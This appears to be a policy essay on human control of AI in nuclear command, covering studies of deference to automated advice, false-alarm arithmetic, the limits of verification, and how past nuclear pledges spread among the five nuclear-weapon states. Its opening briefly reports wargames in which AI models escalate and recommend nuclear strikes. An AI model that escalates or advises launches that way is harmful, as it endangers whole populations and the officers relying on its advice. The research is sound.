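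Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models provide data about models but very little about crises that humans control. They do not find the escalation in these games surprising. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Models cannot learn from the doubts that officials express in private.

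The main limitation of these games is that nobody had to decide whether to follow a model's advice. A model's recommendation to launch a nuclear strike does little harm if every officer rejects it.

### How far people defer to automated advice

In the most relevant recent study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then usually received an opinion from an AI system or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could keep or change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

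When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and the members of the public 18.2% of the time, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. The cadets made few such errors, so their true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 12%. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference but cannot prove it.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they learned that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. This is encouraging for nuclear command because it suggests that officers who know a system's record can adjust their trust in it.

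The 8.3% figure may still understate how easily a machine can mislead someone. It appears to include cases where a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI. Those cadets had no reason to switch, so they were not counted as following the advice.

People can also make mistakes by ignoring a machine, so a human check can add errors as well as remove them. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

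Experienced professionals in a medical experiment did far worse than the cadets. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

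The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast. The cadets could compare three visible features of the aircraft with a guide, whereas a mammogram requires a subtle judgment. Another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check. It also reports that showing users the reasons for a recommendation does not reliably help and can increase their trust in a wrong one. A missile warning is probably closer to the mammogram, because the officer cannot see the missile and has to judge it through other instruments.

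People may not notice how far a machine sways them. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on simulated decisions to kill, in which participants reversed their judgments about who was an enemy when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. By contrast, participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, often said that they distrusted the machine's morals, and none reported following it blindly. These self-reports may be accurate, but they are weaker evidence of independence than people's actions.

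There is less evidence about senior officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. None of these studies tested the crews who watch for nuclear attacks.

### An illustration with one false alarm a year

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system raises one false alarm a year. If officers wrongly endorse 1% of false alarms, they pass one to the leader every century on average. If they endorse 50%, they pass one on every two years. Both arrangements satisfy a pledge that a human makes the final decision.

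More accurate software does not necessarily help. The last two rows of the table show what happens if a new program raises only one false alarm every ten years.

| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Share that officers wrongly endorse | False warnings reaching the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officers, old software | 1 | 1% | One in 100 years |
| Deferential officers, old software | 1 | 50% | One in 2 years |
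| Careful officers, new software | 0.1 | 1% | One in 1,000 years |
| Deferential officers, new software | 0.1 | 50% | One in 20 years |

If the new program's good record makes careful officers defer to it, the leader will receive five times as many false warnings as before. This is a realistic worry because a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

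A second officer or sensor could greatly reduce the danger from false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. Two such checks that each miss 10% of false alarms would together miss only 1%. But if both officers rely on the same program, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the second check adds little.

The Lima sentence therefore covers none of the factors that determine how many false warnings reach the president. The 2022 Western pledge requires a human check on alarms but sets no standard for how good that check must be.

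### Why software resists inspection

Inspectors can check limits on missiles because missiles are large, slow to build and hard to hide. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Their findings remained good evidence for some time because neither country could rebuild its missile force quickly.

A government could show inspectors one program, then change it minutes after they left or run another on a computer they never saw. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a program's contents, and return later to check whether the program had changed. But they would have to trust the computer that calculated the fingerprint, and they would learn nothing about any other computer.

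Inspectors might not learn much from reading a warning system's program. A neural network's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers produced by training, and nobody can reliably predict from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Inspectors would have to test it on realistic data, such as recordings of missile tracks. The test would reveal what the state's sensors can and cannot detect, which an enemy could use to evade the warning system or trick it into reporting an attack. A government that refuses inspection may therefore be protecting its deterrent rather than cheating, but its rivals could not tell which.

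Inspectors with full access to the software still could not tell whether humans are in control, because the careful and the deferential officers in the illustration could be using the same program on the same screens. Inspectors would also need to know how officers behave during a real alarm. They could watch a drill, but most crews would presumably be more careful than usual with foreign inspectors in the room.

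### Partial ways of checking

Governments could still offer each other some evidence, most easily by describing their practices in more detail. A state might declare that officers always check an AI warning against a second kind of sensor, or that no AI transmits launch orders. Outsiders could not confirm this, but lying about specifics is riskier than lying in general terms because a leak or an accident could expose the lie.

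Physical separation, such as the air gap that the Future of Life Institute proposes around the launch command, is easier to inspect because it concerns hardware. If the gap is real, warning software cannot launch anything by itself, whatever its code contains. But inspectors would need access to some of a country's most secret rooms, and they might miss a hidden link. The gap also would not stop an officer from passing on a false warning by telephone.

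A government could instead invite foreign officers to an exercise in which the organisers secretly introduce a false alarm. It could protect its secrets by using a mock-up with invented data. The visitors would learn that the crew can catch an error, but not how often crews do so during routine duty.

Exchanging test methods may be the most practical option, because a government can do so without sharing its software. The aircraft task that Kahn and colleagues used needs no secret data, so each of the five states could give it to its own officers and publish the results, though few armed forces would want to reveal how often their officers can be fooled. Jensen and colleagues have released their scenarios and answers, and they recommend repeating each question, shuffling the options and changing the country. A defence ministry could test a secret model the same way, but its rivals would have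 to trust the results it reported.

### A numerical limit on accidental launch

War on the Rocks proposes a limit on the probability of accidental launch, which would let each government arrange people and machines as it liked. The proposal is modelled on American nuclear power rules. Regulators of nuclear power at first mostly prescribed particular safety equipment. From 1975, analysts also mapped the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimated the probability of each. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

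In the illustration, one such chain would run from a false alarm to an officer's endorsement to a leader's order. If a leader ordered a launch after one in 1,000 endorsed false warnings, the yearly probability of a mistaken launch under the old software would be about 1 in 100,000 with careful officers and 1 in 2,000 with deferential ones. Both would exceed a limit of one in a million.

Nobody knows the figure for the leader, which would depend on the person and the moment, since a warning is far more believable during a war than in a quiet week. The figure can't be derived from history either. About 80 years without an accidental nuclear attack are statistically compatible with a constant risk of almost 4% a year. Proving from experience alone that the annual risk is below one in a million would take about three million years without an accident.

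Analysts estimating the chance of a very rare reactor disaster can at least measure how often pumps and valves fail. For nuclear command, analysts would have to guess how AI handles events unlike any in its training data and how officers behave when they believe they may be about to die, and also allow for enemies trying to deceive the system. Several safeguards could fail together, for example if one cyberattack corrupted both the warning and the second source meant to check it. General Cotton, then in charge of American nuclear forces, acknowledged part of this problem when he called for research on the "cascading effects of AI models".

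Rough estimates could still help a government choose between designs, even if it doesn't know the total risk. In the illustration, a mistaken launch is 50 times as likely with deferential officers as with careful ones, whatever figure is used for the leader, as long as the leader treats warnings from both groups the same way.

A numerical limit is less promising as an agreement among the five. Besides the problem of secret data, each state would have to admit publicly that it accepts some chance of starting a nuclear war by accident. A limit alone would also permit fully automatic launch if a state's analysts judged the machine reliable enough, which would contradict pledges four of the five have made.

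### Whether a pledge needs verification

War on the Rocks also objects that there is no simple way to verify the existing pledges. Verification matters most when a state can gain by cheating, as it can by hiding extra missiles to use in a war. A state that secretly lets software launch its weapons mainly increases its own risk of destruction by mistake, so it has little reason to break its promise.

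The main exception is a state that might want automatic retaliation because it fears losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union had this fear when its designers considered a version of Perimeter without a crew. Such a state would also have a reason to reveal the system, since it cannot deter enemies who do not know about it. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so rivals cannot count on an announcement.

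A pledge can also influence the government that makes it, even without foreign inspectors. Officials can write it into the requirements for new command systems, officers can cite it when someone proposes removing a check, and a legislature can turn it into law, as the US Congress partly did in 2024.

The argument that a pledge of human control would reassure other governments is weaker. In a crisis, Chinese leaders would want to know whether American officers might mistake a Chinese space launch for an attack, and they could not learn that from a statement about who makes the final decision. An unverified pledge could even do some harm if governments treated the problem as solved and stopped working on how officers check warnings.

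The five states have good reason not to have a treaty on AI in nuclear command, because compliance would be difficult to verify, but this does not explain why they have no joint statement. All five made their January 2022 promise on unauthorised or unintended nuclear use with no means of checking it, and four of them have made pledges on human control that also have no means of being checked. Verification was not among the main complaints of the four states that voted against the UN resolution on nuclear command.

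Verification could still matter indirectly, through Russia's demand for definitions. A precise definition of human control might require two officers or a second sensor, and governments would then ask how anyone could check that these were in place. That question doesn't arise with a vague sentence, which may be part of why two presidents were able to agree on one.

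## Earlier pledges that spread from a few states to many

The five nuclear-weapon states have twice jointly adopted a pledge that began between Washington and Moscow. In 2000 they declared that they did not aim their nuclear weapons at any country, and in January 2022 they affirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. The statements on human control might spread in the same way. Other efforts did not win the agreement of all five, including two attempts to put human control of nuclear weapons into a wider text on military AI.

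### Missiles aimed at nobody

On 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that by the end of May they would stop aiming long-range missiles at each other's countries. The United States replaced the target coordinates in its missiles' guidance computers with points in the open ocean, so that a missile launched by accident would probably kill nobody.

The de-targeting promise spread mostly through bilateral agreements. Britain and Russia made it in February 1994, and China and Russia did so that September. France announced in 1997 that its own forces no longer had targets. In June 1998 Clinton and Jiang Zemin made the same promise for the United States and China. China had earlier wanted such a deal to include an American pledge of no first use, but it settled for de-targeting alone. It later accepted the Lima sentence without a no-first-use pledge as well.

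By then all five had made the promise in some form, so a joint version required no change from their missile crews. On 1 May 2000, France's representative spoke for the five at the NPT review conference in New York, according to the United Nations' *France, on Behalf of Five Nuclear-Weapon States, Tells Review Conference* (2000). Their ambassadors circulated the full statement with the *Letter dated 1 May 2000 from the representatives of France* (de La Fortelle, Sha and colleagues, 2000). In its tenth paragraph, the five states declared that "none of our nuclear weapons are targeted at any State". This went further than the earlier deals between pairs of states, because it covered every country and every kind of nuclear weapon.

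Relations among the five were poor. A year earlier, NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Russian and Chinese objections, and an American aircraft had hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But this was the first review conference since the NPT's parties had agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, and the five shared an interest in showing that they took their disarmament obligations seriously. They had limited success. RFE/RL (2000) reported that the statement gave no timetable for disarmament and that arms control groups and non-nuclear countries thought it did not go far enough.

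The de-targeting paragraph was also modest. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that reported from the conference, noted that states can retarget their weapons relatively quickly, in some cases within minutes. Delegates still welcomed the paragraph as a way to build confidence.

The five states' pledge not to target their nuclear weapons at one another is the closest precedent for a pledge on human control. It concerns settings inside a weapon system's computers, which no outsider can see, so a government could change them back without anyone noticing. All five states made the pledge anyway, and they repeated it in January 2022.

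The de-targeting pledge probably survived because keeping it required so little, but other parts of the 2000 statement did not last. The five called the treaty limiting missile defences "a cornerstone of strategic stability", but the United States withdrew from it two years later. They also wrote that there should be "no doubt" about their commitment to the nuclear test-ban treaty, although the US Senate had refused to ratify it the previous October. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

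The history of no-first-use pledges from the same period supports that explanation. In a joint statement in September 1994, Russia and China agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other and never to use nuclear weapons first against each other. All five nuclear-weapon states had adopted de-targeting within six years, but the mutual no-first-use pledge has never spread beyond Russia and China, because the three Western states would have had to change when they might use their weapons.

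### The sentence from 1985

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at Geneva in November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". All five nuclear-weapon states endorsed that statement 36 years later.

Most of that movement came in the last seven months. During Donald Trump's first term, Russia had proposed repeating the sentence, without success. Joe Biden agreed to do so with Vladimir Putin in June 2021, and Xi Jinping affirmed it with Putin later that month, which brought the number of states endorsing it to three of the five.

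The leaders of all five issued their statement on 3 January 2022. In the text China Daily published as *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022), they also called avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". Former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn noted in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* (2022) that the five had never before affirmed the principle together.

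It is unclear why Britain and France, the last two to join, agreed to the statement. The most likely reason is that an NPT review conference had been due to open the next day, and the five had little disarmament to report. The pandemic forced a postponement only days before, when the text was presumably finished. The leaders also wrote that nuclear weapons should serve to deter aggression for as long as they exist, which would have answered any British or French worry that the statement cast doubt on deterrence.

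The statement did not obviously restrain Russia. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and three days later Putin put its nuclear forces on special alert. The invasion does not strictly contradict the sentence, because Russia has not used a nuclear weapon, but many governments saw the threats that followed as a breach of its spirit.

The sentence has still been useful as agreed wording. The three Western states presented their 2022 pledge on human control as a way to carry out the leaders' statement, and the American, Chinese and Russian presidents returned to the sentence at Shenzhen. A joint sentence on human control might be useful in the same way. It would probably not change anyone's behaviour in a crisis, but diplomats could build on it when relations improved.

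### Five separate promises in 1995

The nuclear-weapon states can also reach a common position without agreeing on a text. In early April 1995 each of the five separately promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belonged to the NPT. On 11 April the UN Security Council took note of these promises in resolution 984.

In 1978, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each pledged, with different conditions, not to use nuclear weapons against states that had none. In 1995, the United States, Britain, France and Russia adopted nearly identical wording, with an exception for a country that joins a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies. China's pledge had no exceptions, and the UN Security Council did not ask the five states to remove the difference.

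An approaching conference explains the timing. On 17 April, the NPT's parties were to meet to decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its initial 25-year term. The five wanted it to last indefinitely. Non-nuclear states could withhold their agreement, and many of them wanted protection from nuclear attack in return for it. They agreed to the indefinite extension in May.

Critics complained that the assurances were only political promises. Some later became firmer through regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons from an area such as Africa or the South Pacific. The nuclear-weapon states can give a treaty's members a legally binding assurance by signing a protocol to it. In their 2000 statement, de La Fortelle and colleagues wrote that their governments' actions on these protocols had made more than 100 states eligible for such an assurance. Some of those states did not yet have one from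 all five, because some of the five had not ratified some of the protocols.

Experts have suggested parallel declarations on AI, which would follow the 1995 format. These would need little drafting because all five states have already put some version of the principle of human control in writing. But readers of the 1995 texts could see that China's promise had no exceptions, whereas similar wording on human control could hide different practices.

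The five could attach their declarations to a joint letter, as they did with their statement in 2000. The Security Council might not be the best place to collect them, because any of the five can veto a resolution there and the United States opposes UN rules on AI.

### Notice of missile launches

A missile test can look like the start of an attack, so several nuclear powers tell one another about tests in advance. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of planned launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. In 1988 they extended this to all launches of their long-range land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, with at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area.

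In November 2002, 93 states adopted the Hague Code of Conduct, a political commitment to give notice of ballistic missile and space launches and to report on missile policies each year. More than 140 states have now joined, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. China has not joined, but it signed a separate agreement with Russia in 2009, which the two countries extended in 2020.

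The United States and China have no such agreement. China has reportedly given Washington some notice of particular tests, but it has not promised to do so every time. China may have stayed out of the code partly because the code grew out of a Western-led group on missile exports to which China does not belong. China's agreement with Russia suggests that it does not object to giving notice in principle.

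Launch notices are useful, which is probably why they have continued even when relations were bad. When Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice under the 1988 agreement. But the system depends on people passing the notices on. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible attack, and Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would use to order a launch.

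Other states can easily detect a large missile launch, so they would soon know if a state had failed to give notice of one. Yet launch notification is the only nuclear pledge of the four that not all five nuclear-weapon states have made. All five have made the de-targeting pledge, which nobody can check. Whether a pledge can be verified therefore does not seem to decide whether it spreads.

### The American declaration of 2023

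On 16 February 2023, the United States presented a draft political declaration on military AI at a conference in The Hague. Its nuclear clause repeated the wording of the 2022 Western pledge but changed it from a promise by three governments into a rule for all states, beginning "States should maintain". The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called the clause a central proposal of the declaration.

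No other country publicly signed that draft, according to Michael Depp, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. By November the clause was gone, and 31 states joined the new version at its launch. Within weeks the total was 47, according to Vergun (2023) in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. It reached 58 a year later, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement*. The states that joined include Britain and Israel but not China or Russia.

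The official explanation was that the subject needed more discussion. Depp (2024) gives a more specific reason in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*: many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that considers any use of nuclear weapons unlawful might well hesitate to endorse a sentence about how to carry out "sovereign decisions" to use them.

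If Depp is right, the obstacle came mainly from countries without nuclear weapons. They had no AI in nuclear command to protect and did not object to human control, but a text meant for every country needed their signatures too. The five would not have this difficulty among themselves, because they all regard their own arsenals as legitimate.

Dropping the clause probably helped bring in the signatories, but the United States also spent those months negotiating the rest of the text with other governments, and countries are more likely to sign a text they helped write. Depp describes changes to many individual words and a new reference to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

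Some of the remaining provisions in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* are relevant to nuclear command without naming it. Under these provisions, senior officials should oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications", people who use a system should have enough training to understand its limits, and states should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. On a plain reading, all three would apply to a launch-warning program. They are in some ways more useful than the Lima sentence because they concern whether people can catch a machine's mistakes.

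The declaration's endorsers promised to keep discussing how to apply it, but that work depended heavily on the United States, which organised much of it. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Michael Horowitz, who wrote the declaration while at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn describe the United States under Trump as stepping back from leadership on the subject. They suggest that other forums could take over some of the training and advice "previously done" under the declaration.

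### The REAIM summits

The 2023 conference that the Netherlands hosted in The Hague was the first REAIM summit. It produced a modest call to action that did not mention human control of nuclear weapons. Around 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*.

The hosts added the nuclear clause at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. The REAIM *Blueprint for Action* (2024) repeats the 2022 wording almost unchanged, but adds "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons" at the end. This addition addresses the objection Depp describes, because a country could support human control without accepting nuclear weapons as permanent. The UN General Assembly took a similar approach in resolution 80/23 a year later.

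Spreading a pledge from a few states to many seems to have worked for countries without nuclear weapons. Sixty-one states supported the Seoul text, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, 2024). Four of them have nuclear weapons, namely France, Britain, the United States and Pakistan (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). Pakistan's support is the only case so far of the 2022 wording spreading to another nuclear-armed state, though in a weaker form. The three Western states had promised to maintain human control, while the Seoul text only invites everyone to stress how crucial it is.

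China sent a representative to Seoul but did not endorse the text. The organisers did not invite Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Without Russia, the summit could not have produced an agreement among all five states.

About 30 governments that attended did not endorse the Seoul text, and most of them had no nuclear weapons for its nuclear clause to restrict. The clause may help explain why China did not endorse it, since China had endorsed the earlier text without the clause, but the whole document was also more demanding. Lee quotes Giacomo Persi Paoli, of the UN's disarmament research institute, as warning that going "too fast, too soon" could put many countries off.

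#### The 2026 text

The third REAIM summit was planned for September 2025 but took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, as Bruun and colleagues record. None of the 28 paragraphs of its text, *Pathways to Action*, mentions nuclear weapons. The text refers to two UN resolutions on military AI in general but not to the one on nuclear command.

The text comes closest to addressing AI in nuclear command in a paragraph on decision-support software. Such software "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and the degree of human involvement should depend on factors such as the system's capabilities and the operator's training and fatigue. The text also suggests arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Both ideas would be relevant to nuclear warning, where a tired officer may have only minutes to question a computer's output, but no government has to apply them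 there.

The United States and China did not sign the A Coruña declaration, even though it left out the nuclear clause. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed, Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The number had grown to 45 by the time of an undated list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which includes France, Britain and Pakistan but not the United States, China or Russia. China's absence from a declaration without the nuclear clause makes it less likely that the clause kept it out in 2024.

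Delegates told Waldersee that uncertainty about US-European relations had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries do not. Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. None of these explanations is about nuclear command.

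It is unclear why the clause disappeared. An independent commission set up by the first summit had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) describes its omission from the later summit's text as unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That explains why there was no call for a treaty, but not why the summit dropped the softer Seoul clause, which four nuclear-armed states had already accepted. The hosts may have hoped that a text without the clause would attract the United States or China, but there is no direct evidence of this.

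China may prefer other forums. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes a statement, apparently Chinese, that "relevant weapon systems" should always remain under human control and that the United Nations should play its due role. China also proposed its own principles in a 2021 position paper, including that countries never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, and that each set up a mechanism to hold people accountable. The United States and China have each written principles meant for all countries, and neither has joined the other's.

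### Conditions that recur

The table compares how far the six pledges spread. For REAIM, it covers only the nuclear clause.

| Pledge | First made by | Widest reach | Missing from the five | Made close to an NPT conference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-targeting | United States and Russia, 1994 | All five, 2000 | None | Yes |
| "A nuclear war cannot be won" | United States and Soviet Union, 1985 | All five, 2022 | None | Yes |
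| Assurances to non-nuclear states | Separate governments, by 1978 | All five in parallel, 1995 | None | Yes |
| Notice of launches | United States and Soviet Union, 1971 | More than 140 states | China | No |
| American declaration on military AI | United States, 2023 | 58 states by November 2024 | China and Russia | No |
| REAIM nuclear clause | Three Western states, 2022 | 61 states, 2024 | China and Russia | No |

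All three pledges that reached all five states did so within two weeks of an NPT conference or its planned opening (last column). The conferences gave the five a deadline and an audience they wanted to satisfy.

The successful pledges also left the five states' nuclear forces largely as they were. De-targeting required new settings in some computers, the 1985 sentence required no changes, and the assurances ruled out attacks that the five had little reason to plan. A pledge of no first use would have required more of some of them, and it did not spread to all five after 1994.

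In all three cases, Russia and China had accepted the substance before the five acted together. They had done so with each other, with the United States, or in their own national statements. A joint statement then let them repeat an existing position instead of giving way to the West.

Who wrote a pledge also seems to affect which governments join it, but less consistently. The five states wrote their own texts in 1995, 2000 and 2022. China did not join the Hague Code, and neither China nor Russia joined the American declaration. But in 2023 China endorsed the first REAIM text, which the Dutch hosts had put forward, so a government will sometimes join another's document if doing so commits it to little.

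The five nuclear-weapon states did not need good relations to issue joint statements. They issued their 2000 statement after the war over Kosovo and their 2022 statement while Russian troops were massing near Ukraine. But both statements came before the invasion, after which governments adopted a rule against "business as usual" with Russia.

Six cases cannot prove that any of these conditions is necessary. They are well-known pledges chosen for their similarity to the AI statements rather than at random, and many others must have failed before anyone published a draft. The conditions also tend to occur together. The five may need something to announce at NPT conferences and so choose pledges that require little of them. The conference would then explain the timing of a pledge but not why they agreed to it. The 1995 assurances did not start with an agreement between two states, so they are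 evidence of another way to get all five to agree.

### How AI compares in 2026

The Lima sentence easily meets the condition of requiring little from states, since it matches what all five already say about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The broader 2022 wording would require more, because it also covers warning and advice. If the earlier cases are a guide, all five are far more likely to adopt the Lima sentence.

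The timing is worse because the obvious occasion, the review conference of April and May 2026, has passed, and the next one is in 2031. The preparatory meetings before then will attract less attention and put less pressure on the five to produce something.

Non-nuclear states also have less influence than in 1995, when they could refuse to extend the NPT. Today they can only vote for resolutions and make appeals. Depp had suggested that if China and Russia would not join, the three Western states should take their pledge to the NPT's other members to build pressure. Many countries have since supported human control at the Seoul summit and in the General Assembly, but none of them has an obvious way to penalize Russia for refusing.

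The largest gap in support for human control over nuclear weapons is that Russia has never affirmed the principle jointly with another nuclear power. Russia was one of the first two states to agree to de-targeting, the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won, and launch notification, and it helped bring China into the first two of these pledges. Depp expected Russia to resist the principle because it favours nuclear systems that "blur the line of human control".

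A joint statement by Russia and China would fill that gap, as their statements of 1994 and 2021 did for the earlier pledges. It would need only the Lima sentence, which China has already accepted, and Russia would not have to sign anything written in Washington. Russia's earlier opposition to such language and China's reluctance to expose a difference with Moscow make this less likely. The dialogue on nuclear risks promised at Shenzhen could lead to the same result with the United States taking part, if the three governments agree to include AI.

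If Russia joined one of the others, the five might need little more to reach a joint position. Britain and France would have nothing new to concede, and France again coordinates the P5 process, as it did when the five leaders issued their statement in January 2022.
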